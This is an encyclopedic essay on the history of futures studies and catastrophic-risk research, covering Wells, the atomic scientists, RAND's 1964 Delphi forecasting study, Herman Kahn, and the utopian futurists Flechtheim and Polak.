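# Catastrophic-Risk Research and Futures Studies: A History of Their Relations

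## What futures studies and catastrophic-risk research are

Futures studies is the organised study of what could happen, what is likely to happen and what people would like to happen, usually over decades. It took shape after the Second World War, mainly in the United States and Western Europe, and by 1973 it had institutes, journals and a world federation. Catastrophic-risk research is the study of human extinction, global collapse and other worldwide disasters as one subject, whatever their cause. It became a field of its own around 2002. Not everyone who knows both fields would call catastrophic-risk research part of futures studies, but a newcomer could easily assume it is, because researchers in both look a long way ahead and hope to change what happens.

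### Futures studies

Sohail Inayatullah's *Futures Studies* (2013) defines the field as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures and of the "worldviews and myths" beneath each of them. The World Futures Studies Federation, one of the field's main international associations, gives the same definition in *What is Futures Studies?*

A fishing town on a low coast, whose council is planning for 2060, can illustrate the difference between possible, probable and preferable futures. Possible futures include a new sea wall, a move inland, a harbour full of wind-farm boats and an empty town. If the sea keeps rising and young people keep leaving, the probable future is a smaller town with more flooding and higher insurance bills. The preferable future depends on whom the council asks, since the hotel owner wants to keep the beach and the skipper wants to keep the quay. A forecaster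 can help the council estimate the probable future, but data cannot settle which future to prefer.

*Path Dependence, Path Breaking, and Path Creation* (Tiberius, 2011) adds "preventable" futures to the list. For the town, one might be a storm surge that destroys the harbour and kills everyone near it. Catastrophic-risk research is mostly about preventable futures that would affect the whole human species.

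The plural "futures" is deliberate. In *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, the historian Elke Seefried credits the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel with coining the word "futuribles" around 1960 for the futures that now seem possible outcomes of the present. In his view, which of them comes about depends on people's decisions. The World Futures Studies Federation still avoids the singular because it holds that "the future" suggests there is only one, and that this has political implications.

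Older names for the subject carry other assumptions. The German political scientist Ossip Flechtheim coined "futurology" in the 1940s. *Futures Studies* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction links that word and "futuristics" to the hope of building a new discipline that would use mathematical tools to predict accurately. Seefried, however, finds that in the United States mainly the media used "futurology", usually to mean forecasts, while in West Germany "Futurologie" implied a left-wing and emancipatory approach. "Futures studies" became more common during the 1970s as a broader term that could include the knowledge of lay people as well as scientists.

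"Foresight" now usually means futures methods applied to the decisions of governments and organisations. A health ministry that commissions scenarios of its workforce in 2045 is doing foresight, even if no one there knows de Jouvenel's work. A scenario here is a structured account of how events could unfold, and need not be a prediction. In *The Namesake*, Sardar (2010) compared the terms "futurology", "foresight" and "futures studies", and preferred the last because it emphasises plurality and diversity.

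Seefried finds three styles of thought among early futures researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. De Jouvenel represents the normative style. He doubted that anyone could have real knowledge of the future, but thought people could work out which futures were desirable and look ahead early enough to bring them closer.

The empirical-positivistic style relied on measurement, modelling and expert judgement. It is represented by Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that grew out of military planning. Helmer wrote in 1967 that possible futures have probabilities which planners can estimate and "to some extent" manipulate. He and his RAND colleagues developed the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

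The writer Robert Jungk represents the critical-emancipatory style. While Helmer sought better answers from experts, Jungk devised "future workshops", in which the people most affected by political decisions took part in the planning and imagined alternatives.

These styles describe only the field's founding years. Futurists in a visionary tradition hold that images of a desirable future help to bring it about, and those in a later interpretive tradition examine the worldviews and interests behind statements about the future. The World Futures Studies Federation, following the futurist Jennifer Gidley, now lists five traditions. Anyone comparing futures studies with catastrophic-risk research therefore has to specify which kind of futures studies they mean, because research that resembles Helmer's work may not resemble Jungk's.

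There is also a sceptical view that futures studies is not really a field. Marien (2010), in *Futures-thinking and identity*, replied to Sardar with a taxonomy of twelve types of futurist. The most numerous are "closet futurists", who think about the future, often in an original way, but don't identify with futures studies. Marien judged that even most contributors to the futures journals have at best a secondary identity as futurists.

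### Catastrophic-risk research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002): a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

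"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term. Broadly, it covers any risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Wars and plagues have already caused death and destruction on that scale more than once, according to the page for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). Some authors define the term more narrowly. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres 2024), a history of the field by two of its own researchers, collects several definitions, one of which requires the deaths of roughly a tenth of the world's population or comparable damage.

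The influenza pandemic of 1918 is an example of a global catastrophe that was not existential. It killed tens of millions of people across the world, but humanity recovered. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that the pandemic barely shows on a graph of world population. Under the one-tenth rule, however, it would not count as a global catastrophe, because even high estimates of the death toll fall well short of a tenth of the world's population.

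If a stable world government stopped technological change for good while feeding and housing everyone, nobody would die as a result, and daily life might be pleasant. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, this would still be an existential catastrophe, of a type he calls "plateauing", in which progress permanently levels off far below what it could have reached. It would not be a global catastrophe in the ordinary sense, because no disaster would have occurred.

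That example depends heavily on what one takes humanity's potential to be. Bostrom's early work drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and to someone who holds that view a permanent halt is an enormous loss. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives the common meaning of existential risk as human extinction or something of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. Beard and Torres report that many recent authors simply write "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse". This narrower usage excludes the comfortable plateau and makes existential risks the worst of the global catastrophic risks.

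Bostrom's definition thus depends on an idea of a preferable future, since nobody can say that humanity has lost its potential without some view, however vague, of what it could have become. This brings catastrophic-risk research closer to de Jouvenel's concerns than its vocabulary of hazards and probabilities suggests.

The emphasis on recovery also has a philosophical source. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the surviving one per cent could have descendants throughout that time. One can reject this argument and still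 worry about extinction, but it explains why people in this field care so much about whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe.

The field is small by academic standards. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents that mention either kind of risk, some only in passing. They filtered these down to 1,105 for their review. Annual output rose from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60 per cent of the publications.

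### Four kinds of relation

Two fields can be related because one descends from the other, or because they share people and institutions, publications, or methods. These relationships are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Descent means that the founders of the newer field got their questions, concepts or training from the older one. To show it, a historian would look at what the founders studied, whom they thanked and what their first papers cite. Beard and Torres point to the novelist H. G. Wells, who called for a scientific study of the future and also wrote essays on human extinction. Even if both fields trace back to him, that would not show that one descends from the other.

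Beard and Torres date the founding of the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and trace the field's outlook to transhumanism and to the form of utilitarianism that seeks to maximize total well-being. Bostrom announced the paper in the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* as an expanded version of a talk at a recent Foresight gathering. Despite its name, the Foresight Institute developed around nanotechnology, so a talk there is not evidence that the paper drew on foresight in the futures-studies sense.

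The two fields share people and institutions when someone holds posts in both, a centre employs both sorts of researcher, or a funder pays for both. Staff lists, curricula vitae and grant records would show this. Given Marien's point about weak identities, though, one article in a futures journal is not enough to make a philosopher a futurist.

The two fields are clearly linked through shared publications. In *Confronting Future Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Futures*, Baum (2015) called futures studies "especially active" in work on catastrophic threats and mentioned several earlier special issues and symposia. *Futures* also published *Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020), a history of the idea of extinction. However, Jehn and colleagues found that *Futures* was among the most frequent journals in their data only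 in the cluster of general, conceptual texts. Research on artificial intelligence, climate or pandemics mostly appeared in other journals.

A journal can also print two kinds of article whose authors never read each other, so citations are a better test. Jehn and colleagues used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. References that only a few documents share count for more. However, their search covered only documents that use the two risk terms, so it cannot show how close those documents are to the rest of futures studies. Daye (2023), in *A movement matured*, applied co-citation analysis to futures studies. This related technique links two works when later authors cite both. Measuring how close the two fields are would require a single map of both literatures.

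Shared methods are the hardest to interpret. Researchers in both fields question experts and write scenarios, but they could have picked up these methods separately or from a common source such as RAND. More specific signs of borrowing are a method with a known origin in futures studies, a citation to the futures literature, or a futurist running the exercise. Beard's *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* is a fairly clear case. It reports an exercise with ParEvo, a tool for building alternative storylines in a group, and draws lessons for both "futures tools" and the global-risk community. This is good evidence that catastrophic-risk research has borrowed from futures studies, but it isn't evidence about how that field began.

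### Branch, offshoot or separate growth

The disputed question is whether catastrophic-risk research is a branch of futures studies, as cardiology is a branch of medicine, or an offshoot that began within futures studies and then left. A third possibility is that it began elsewhere and only later came into contact with futures studies and borrowed from it.

The simplest argument for treating catastrophic-risk research as a branch of futures studies is that extinction is a possible future, so if futures studies covers possible futures, it covers extinction. Baum leans towards this view in placing the 2015 special issue in an "interdisciplinary, futures-oriented tradition". But the argument is too broad, because it would also make futurists of climate modellers and pension actuaries, which is roughly what Marien means by closet futurists. And if Marien is right that futures studies is not a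 field, it is unclear what it would mean to be a branch of it.

Catastrophic-risk research can be called an offshoot of futures studies only if its founders had a background in futures studies. Beard and Torres describe one founder, Bostrom, as trained in philosophy and computer science. They list futures studies among the related fields and chose the label "Existential Risk Studies" partly to match its name, but this places futures studies alongside their field rather than at its origin. Beard and Torres both work in catastrophic-risk research and may know its history better than that of futures studies, but their account favours the view that the two fields developed separately.

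*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry 2023) only partly supports the same reading. It traces the field to Enlightenment traditions of positivism and rationalism and finds relatively little engagement with sociology or social theory. This suggests distance from Jungk and the interpretive tradition, but much less from Helmer, who was also a positivist.

The answer may also depend on the date. Beard and Torres divide the history of catastrophic-risk research into three waves. Transhumanism shaped the first. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, shaped the second. The third draws in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The field could have started separately in 2002 and become a branch of futures studies by 2026, if enough of its people, journals and methods had come to overlap with those of futures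 studies.

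## H. G. Wells, the atomic scientists and RAND, 1901–1967

H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) predicted how machines and science would change human life, and *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) calls it a foundational text of futures studies. Wells had also written about human extinction, but he would matter more as a forerunner of both fields if he had connected extinction with forecasting. He came close in a 1902 lecture, where he argued that science could forecast the human future but deliberately left extinction out of the forecast.

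### Wells on extinction and prediction

Wells wrote about extinction first. His essay "The Extinction of Man" is usually dated 1897, when he reprinted it in a collection, but *The Early Science Journalism of H.G. Wells* (Hughes and Philmus, 1973) traces it to the *Pall Mall Gazette* of 25 September 1894.

Wells argued in *The Extinction of Man* that the fossil record never shows a really dominant species succeeded by its own descendants. Some rare and unimportant animal usually takes over, and he saw no scientific reason why humans should be an exception. He proposed four possible successors or destroyers: giant crabs that could raid the land, octopuses, migratory ants and a new disease. He was partly joking, as when he described octopuses that "stroll up the beaches and batten on excursionists". But in two of the four cases, people help cause their own extinction. European settlers might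 kill off the animals that keep the ants in check, and humanity might unknowingly be breeding a plague that would kill everyone, rather than the 10 to 30 per cent killed by earlier plagues.

The essay is weak as a forecast. Wells claimed that animals had always been overthrown soon after becoming completely dominant, but dinosaurs dominated the land for more than 100 million years. The fossils do show that dominance gives no permanent protection, which is enough to support his argument against complacency.

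By 1902 Wells was more interested in what people could know about the future. He lectured on the subject at the Royal Institution in London on 24 January of that year, according to the Open University's record of a letter from Joseph Conrad. The lecture, published in New York as *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913), started from geology. Nobody had ever seen a pterodactyl, but scientists had worked out how it lived by comparing bones and rocks that had always been lying about. Wells called the past known in this way the "inductive past" and asked why there could not be an inductive future, if investigators searched for operating causes as patiently as geologists had searched for fossils.

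Wells answered the objection that people are unpredictable by comparing them to sand tipped from a cart. No one can tell where a particular grain will land, but anyone can foretell the shape of the heap. He then raised a harder objection himself, that a large grain doesn't influence the others, whereas a Napoleon persuades and compels the people around him. If such individuals matter as much as they seem to, Wells conceded, forecasters can only say what will follow if people act in a certain way. He didn't think they mattered that much. The Spectator (1902) reported his view that the world would be much the same if Napoleon had never been born.

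Near the end of his 1902 lecture "The Discovery of the Future", Wells listed things that could destroy the whole human race, including a mass of matter from space, a disease that killed 100 per cent of people, poison from a comet, and some drug or "wrecking madness". He said nobody could call these impossible on scientific grounds, "and yet one doesn't believe it". He ruled them out of his forecasts by what he called an act of faith, because he believed in the greatness of human destiny.

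His method would have had trouble with them anyway. Sand heaps are a good model for things that average out, such as birth rates or the growth of cities, but not for a single comet or pathogen. The lecture therefore contains an early programme for forecasting and an early list of existential risks, connected only by Wells's optimism. He thought humans were only a phase, and optimistically imagined descendants who would use the Earth as a footstool and reach out among the stars. Transhumanists later said similar things, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that they got the idea from him.

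### The atomic scientists' warnings

Beard and Bronson suggest that Wells's novel *The World Set Free* contains the first discussion of atomic weapons as a danger to human existence. Scientists took up the subject once they could build such weapons. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt that a single nuclear bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, some scientists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they soon dismissed the idea.

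Several Manhattan Project scientists stayed in Chicago after the first controlled chain reaction in 1942. They helped write the Franck report of June 1945, which argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan and foresaw a costly arms race. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki despite their advice, and four months later they published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which was meant to educate the public so that voters would put pressure on politicians. Some of them also helped found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which lobbied decision-makers in Washington.

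The Doomsday Clock belonged to this second effort. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a Manhattan Project scientist, designed it for the magazine's cover in 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The editor moved them to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had exploded thermonuclear weapons. The setting was a judgement rather than a measurement. The Clock was meant to alarm people and also to show them that they could still reduce the danger.

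In 1955 Einstein, other scientists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned in the Russell–Einstein Manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", through radioactive particles that would kill most victims slowly. They wrote "might possibly" because they did not know how far the particles would spread. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk. Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and for later treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

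It is hard to establish how much all this reduced the danger. President Kennedy predicted that there might be 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have ever built the weapons. Beard and Bronson (Bronson then ran the *Bulletin*) take this as evidence that policies and campaigns can work. Kennedy's number may also have been too high. By some estimates, up to 56 states have had the ability to start a weapons programme, and most either never tried or gave up. When a predicted danger does not occur, that alone does not show whether the warning helped prevent it or was wrong.

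### The Delphi study of 1964

Analysts at the RAND Corporation responded to the same weapons differently. Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, traces RAND's interest in prediction to the war years, when scientists tried to work out the patterns of incoming enemy aircraft. In the Cold War, she writes, its researchers saw the future as a matter of survival or annihilation in a coming nuclear war. Where the atomic scientists appealed to citizens, RAND's analysts mostly advised officials, and officials wanted to know how likely a disaster was and which policies would make it less so. (RAND was still in this business in 2024, when it published an assessment of global catastrophic risks.)

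The best-documented early attempt is Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They reasoned that governments already plan schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead with little to go on except intuition, so planners should at least collect it systematically from people who know the subject.

Gordon and Helmer used Delphi, a method in which the experts never meet, so a persuasive speaker or a famous name cannot sway the group. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of these were RAND staff or consultants, and engineers and physical scientists far outnumbered social scientists. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Bertrand de Jouvenel also took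 part, despite his doubts about knowing the future, and Gordon and Helmer thanked him for his encouragement.

Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel shows how the rounds worked:

1. Gordon and Helmer asked for inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They combined the replies into 49 items.
2. For each item, every expert divided 100 per cent of probability among a series of time periods. From this Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance. They put the experts' years in order and noted the median, which is the middle one, and the quartiles, which cut off the earliest and latest quarters. For reliable weather forecasts the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so half the answers lay between those two years.
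3. They judged that ten items had reached a reasonable consensus, announced it and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 for more work, reworded some of them and asked people with unusual dates to give reasons.
4. They showed the panel the majority opinion next to the minority's reasons and asked for dates again.

The second-round quartiles for one item, the correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes, were 1982 and 2033. By the fourth round they had narrowed to 1990 and 2010, with a median of 2000. Across all the repeated questions on four of the panels, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original.

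In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the war panel estimated the probability of "another major war". The median was 10 per cent within ten years. For war within 25 years, the report's summary gives 25 per cent and a later section gives 20, perhaps because the estimates fell between June and January. Andersson mistakes the 25 per cent median for the share of experts who called a nuclear war highly probable. The panel thought a war would most likely grow out of a political crisis (45 per cent) or a smaller war already under way (37 per cent). It gave inadvertence 11 per cent and a surprise attack 7 per cent.

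Gordon and Helmer called even a 20 per cent chance of war "clearly intolerable". The panel appraised 42 proposals for reducing it, and rated stronger conventional forces for the West and better-protected command systems near the top. If governments vigorously pursued the measures each member favoured, the panel's median probability of war would fall by 70 per cent or more, but the typical member expected his or her own estimate to fall by only 25 to 33 per cent. Both figures can be correct because a group's median can fall by a larger proportion than its typical member's estimate.

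One panellist worried that publishing such numbers might change them. Gordon and Helmer answered by letting *f(x)* be the probability of an event once someone has announced that its probability is *x*. A forecast is consistent if *f(x) = x*, meaning that it is still correct after it is announced. Suppose, to invent an example, that war has a 20 per cent chance if nobody announces a forecast, and that each percentage point of announced risk frightens governments into lowering the real risk by half a point. Then *f(x) = 20 − x/2*. Announcing 20 per cent would lower the risk to 10 per cent, making the forecast wrong, while announcing about 13.3 per cent would be correct. The atomic scientists had no reason to look for a consistent forecast, because they would have been delighted if publishing a warning made it false.

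### Does agreement make a forecast accurate?

Andersson writes that in the logic of Delphi, "convergence of opinion translated into accuracy of prediction". In 1967 Helmer promised that the new methods would let people handle social and political problems as confidently as problems in physics and chemistry. Gordon and Helmer were more careful in their 1964 report, where they claimed no reliability for their predictions, but they still stopped asking about an item once the panel agreed on it.

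A panel can converge without learning anything. Its membership can change, and more than half the people on the war panel answered only one questionnaire. Members can also drift towards the majority view, which they can see between rounds. Gordon and Helmer admitted that Delphi exerts a mild, anonymous social pressure. As in Wells's sand heap, individual errors tend to cancel when they are independent, but feedback between rounds makes the answers less independent, and averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares.

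The members of the war panel probably all lacked at least one important fact. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use nuclear weapons and a fellow officer prevented it. Beard and Bronson note that the incident stayed largely unknown until 2002. In the months after the crisis, the panellists who answered both the first and last questionnaires lowered their estimates of the likelihood of war or left them unchanged, and none raised the ten-year figure. They may have been right to do so, even without knowing about the incident.

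Rewording can also produce agreement. The automation panel was first asked when machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked about a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The median answer was first 1995 and then 1990, with final quartiles of 1984 and 2000. The second question is clearer but much narrower, and part of the apparent progress came from giving up the first one.

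Some of the forecasts are specific enough to compare with what happened.

| Development | Median | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat reached worldwide coverage in 1969 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Doctors in Paris reported successful gene therapy for an immune disorder in 2000 |
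| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station by 2000 |
| Regional weather control at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Still out of reach in 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Still out of reach in 2000 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Programs that could read such a test, diagrams included, came only in the 2020s |

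These few items are too small a sample to judge the whole study, but they show that experts can agree and still be wrong. The panels converged on dates for both gene therapy and the IQ machine. They were right to the year about gene therapy but about three decades too early on the IQ machine. A reader could not have told from the width of the final ranges which forecast was wrong. If anything, the experts agreed more closely about the machine.

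The population panel, by contrast, guessed too low. It expected slower growth than past trends implied, with 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The actual population was about 6.1 billion in 2000 and passed 8 billion in 2022. Gordon and Helmer had wondered at the time whether another round of questions would have made the panel less optimistic. On space, their picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon. The space panel's estimates for the following 15 years had fallen within very narrow ranges, which the two men attributed to the space programme's firm timetable. That timetable depended on continued funding from politicians as well as on the technical feasibility that engineers could judge.

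The war forecast cannot be scored in this way. No world war had broken out by 1989, which is consistent with a probability of 20 per cent, but nearly as consistent with 5 or 50 per cent. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the probability of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 was 61 per cent, and add that we may never know the real figure. Anyone who forecasts a one-off catastrophe has this problem, including the expert panels that estimate existential risks today.

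Defenders of the method can reply that accuracy was never its only purpose. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, grants that forecasts are often inaccurate and proposes judging them by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from uncertainty that people could have avoided. The 1964 study did some good by that standard. The two panels that considered a direct link between brains and computers gave medians of 2020 and 2010, but they fairly acknowledged that nobody knew by giving ranges that ran to "never" and to the year 2600. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* also credits the RAND studies of the mid-1960s with much of the early impetus for futures research.

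### Herman Kahn and the day after

Herman Kahn, a strategist who worked at RAND until 1961, was more interested in what would follow a nuclear war than in whether one would happen. He used what Time's *The Futurists* calls "scenario writing". A Kahn scenario might begin with a crisis over Berlin and go through each side's moves until anywhere from a few cities to a few hundred had been destroyed. The scenario was meant to make planners notice decisions that they would otherwise first face during a war.

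Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a notorious table of "tragic but distinguishable" postwar states. In the table, the economy would take one year to recover if two million Americans died, ten years if 20 million died, 50 years if 80 million died and a century if 160 million died, which was most of the population at the time. Below the table, Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He thought that in most cases they would not, and that the majority of survivors and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives.

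The table was meant to counter the belief that all nuclear wars are equally bad. If they were, shelters and evacuation plans would be pointless. But if a war with 20 million dead is less bad than one with 40 million, a policy that reduces the deaths from 40 million to 20 million saves 20 million people.

Kahn's book appalled many readers. James Newman, reviewing it in *Scientific American*, called it a tract on how to plan and justify mass murder. A serious moral objection was that leaders who believe their country can recover from a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one. Kahn also had no cases from which to derive his recovery times, because no modern country had lost a large part of its population in a few days. His figures assumed that the survivors would keep cooperating and that the land would still feed them. In the 1980s, climate scientists warned that smoke from burning cities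 could darken the sky and ruin harvests far from the fighting, a danger Kahn had not considered.

Kahn answered his critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He argued that refusing to discuss nuclear war would not make it less likely, and he asked those who complained of his icy rationality whether they would prefer a warm, human mistake. This is a good reply to people who objected to the subject, but it does not support his estimates of recovery times, which remain guesses in round numbers.

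Kahn, who had tabulated the projected deaths from nuclear war, went on to study the future more generally. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a study of the next 33 years. He also joined a group on the same period that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had asked the sociologist Daniel Bell to create. He was now one of the best-known futurists in the world. Andersson calls him the futurists' bête noire, and peace-minded futurists built much of their own field in opposition to work like his.

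### Steve Fuller's defence of Kahn

Half a century later, the sociologist Steve Fuller argued that Kahn's attitude to catastrophe was better than the concept of existential risk. His essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) appeared after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew attention to the dangers of artificial intelligence. Fuller is sympathetic to transhumanism, so this was partly a dispute between people who share many hopes for technology.

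Fuller compares the reasoning behind existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of eternal damnation outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. In the same way, an extremely bad outcome makes up for its tiny probability, and he fears that people will conclude they should halt research altogether. He thinks this reasoning overestimates our power to build something that would kill everyone and underestimates our ability to recover from our mistakes. In another essay for the IEET, he adds that a disaster which kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one which kills us all, and calls the Cold War the gold standard for thinking about such cases.

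Fuller reads Kahn as wanting people to invent, before the disaster, the technologies they would need the day after it. He thinks this was politically easier than trying to prevent the disaster, for example through unilateral disarmament. Such technologies are also useful if the disaster never comes. Fuller's main example is the internet, which he describes as a communication network meant to survive a nuclear attack. He prefers tools that are easy to repair after an unforeseen failure to tools built to withstand every foreseen one. He would like social scientists to ask experts and lay people what they would most miss after various catastrophes, so that innovators could start work on replacements.

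Fuller's history is less well supported than he makes it sound. A RAND engineer, Paul Baran, did design a network to survive a nuclear attack, but the people who built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted to share scarce computers. Nor does the absence of nuclear war show that Kahn's advice was good, since Pugwash's supporters could equally cite it as evidence for their own approach.

The comparison with Pascal also fits some risks better than others. RAND's panel put the chance of a major war at 20 per cent or more within 25 years, which is high enough to worry about without appealing to infinite stakes. Fuller is more convincing when he argues that a fixation on extinction can lead people to neglect disasters that most of humanity would survive. But planning for recovery doesn't compete with prevention in the way he suggests, because a government can store seed and negotiate arms treaties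 in the same year. His argument also depends on the claim that nothing we make could kill everyone, which he asserts without much support. If he is wrong, Kahn's approach has little to offer, because Kahn's table includes only outcomes in which someone is left to rebuild.

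## Futures studies as the search for a better world, 1943–1973

While Herman Kahn was estimating how long the survivors of a nuclear war would need to rebuild, several European writers were asking what kind of world people should build. Three of them, Ossip Flechtheim, Fred Polak and Robert Jungk, had fled the Nazis or resisted them. Andersson finds that they kept worrying about whether the future was bound to be evil after what totalitarian states had done with technology, or whether people could again hope for something from it. Their answers became the visionary tradition of futures studies.

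### Flechtheim's futurology

Flechtheim grew up in a Jewish family in Germany and reached the United States in 1939. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Futurology* (2011), he coined the word "futurology" in 1943 while teaching at an American college. At first he meant something closer to forecasting than to utopia. In *Futurology* (1972), an essay from the years after Hiroshima that Alvin Toffler later reprinted, Flechtheim described the subject as history projected into a new dimension of time.

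Flechtheim borrowed Bertrand Russell's distinction between mathematical probability and "degree of credibility". Mathematical probability applies to classes of similar events, such as deaths among people with life insurance, while degree of credibility applies to a single proposition and takes account of all the relevant evidence. Flechtheim thought many of the important questions about society concerned single propositions, so a futurologist would often have to settle for credibility.

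Flechtheim took his model of a credible forecast from Friedrich Engels, who predicted a generation before 1914 that a European war would bring long trench warfare, stalemate in the west and a Russian defeat followed by revolution. Engels had reasoned from trends in several connected systems. H. G. Wells predicted in 1933 that a German-Polish quarrel over Danzig would start the next world war, and his date was only months off, but Flechtheim attributed this more or less to chance. Judging forecasts by their reasoning as well as their results is sensible, but Flechtheim gave no way of measuring credibility in advance, and a forecaster can make almost any story about trends sound credible.

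Flechtheim also asked what use futurology would be if it showed that civilisation was doomed. Even assuming that nobody could prevent the collapse, he thought people should be told. A few might escape, as people escape a storm after a weather warning, and carry the best of their culture into a later civilisation. Dayé (2021), in *The Cultural Embedding of Foreknowledge in Modern Society*, considers Flechtheim's most influential conviction to be that people have a right to know what to expect, even if the knowledge makes them despair.

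By 1968, when he published the book *Futurologie* in West Germany, Flechtheim had given utopia a much larger role. He opened the book with two encyclopedia entries for "futurology". The West German entry defined it as a systematic and critical analysis of future issues, while the East German entry called it an attempt by "bourgeois scientists" to predict the development of capitalism. Flechtheim wanted to free the future from the control of both blocs.

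He now objected that forecasting is conservative, because a forecaster who extends present trends also extends the arms race. His remedy was systematic utopian reflection, which meant comparing what is possible and what is necessary with what is desirable. If people want to live in safety and the trend is towards more warheads, the comparison shows that the trend is irrational, and people can start asking how to stop it. In his early essay, by contrast, he had supposed that futurology could not bring the future any closer to "our heart's desire".

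### Polak and the image of the future

Polak, a Dutch sociologist who also worked on his country's post-war planning system, made a bolder claim for utopias. He published his main book in 1955 under a title that means "the future is past tense". The American peace activist Elise Boulding translated it, and an abridged English edition, *The Image of the Future*, came out in 1973.

An image of the future, in Polak's sense, is a shared picture of a world quite unlike the present one, such as the Kingdom of God or a classless society. He held that the rise and fall of these images "precedes or accompanies" the rise and fall of cultures. To explain this link, Boulding argues in *Why Imagine The Future?* that people constantly imagine things that do not exist yet, that these pictures inspire their intentions, and that families, companies and nations make daily choices that move them towards what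 they have imagined.

Polak sorted images of the future by two questions, whether existence is good and whether people can change it. A hermit who answers no to both can only wait for God. Someone who thinks the world is terrible but that people can change it has a reason to join a campaign. Most of the atomic scientists probably held this view.

He drew his evidence from some three thousand years of Mediterranean and Western European history, from the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers to the utopias of the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. He read each period's visions as forerunners of what the society later became. He concluded that the West of his own day had, for the first time in that history, no positive image of the future left. He blamed the belief that history follows natural laws, Marx's defeat of the utopian socialists and the rival forecasts of the superpowers. He thought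 advertisers, politicians and warmongers had taken over the future instead.

Polak's phrase "precedes or accompanies" doesn't establish that images of the future cause cultures to rise or decline. An image that only accompanies a culture's rise may be a symptom of it, because prosperity makes it easy to believe in a golden age. Even an image that comes first need not be a cause, because people can see trouble coming. Suppose the merchants of a port notice that the harbour is silting up and turn gloomy twenty years before trade collapses. A historian who read their letters would find that the gloom preceded the decline, as Polak's theory predicts, although the silt caused both.

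To separate cause from symptom, Polak would have needed to compare societies in similar circumstances with different images. Instead, he had a set of closely connected cultures, known mostly from the writings of their literate minorities. Nazi Germany is also an awkward case for him. Its leaders' vivid image of a thousand-year empire moved millions of people, but the country was in ruins after twelve years. That suggests images affect what people do, but a powerful image is not a sign of a healthy culture.

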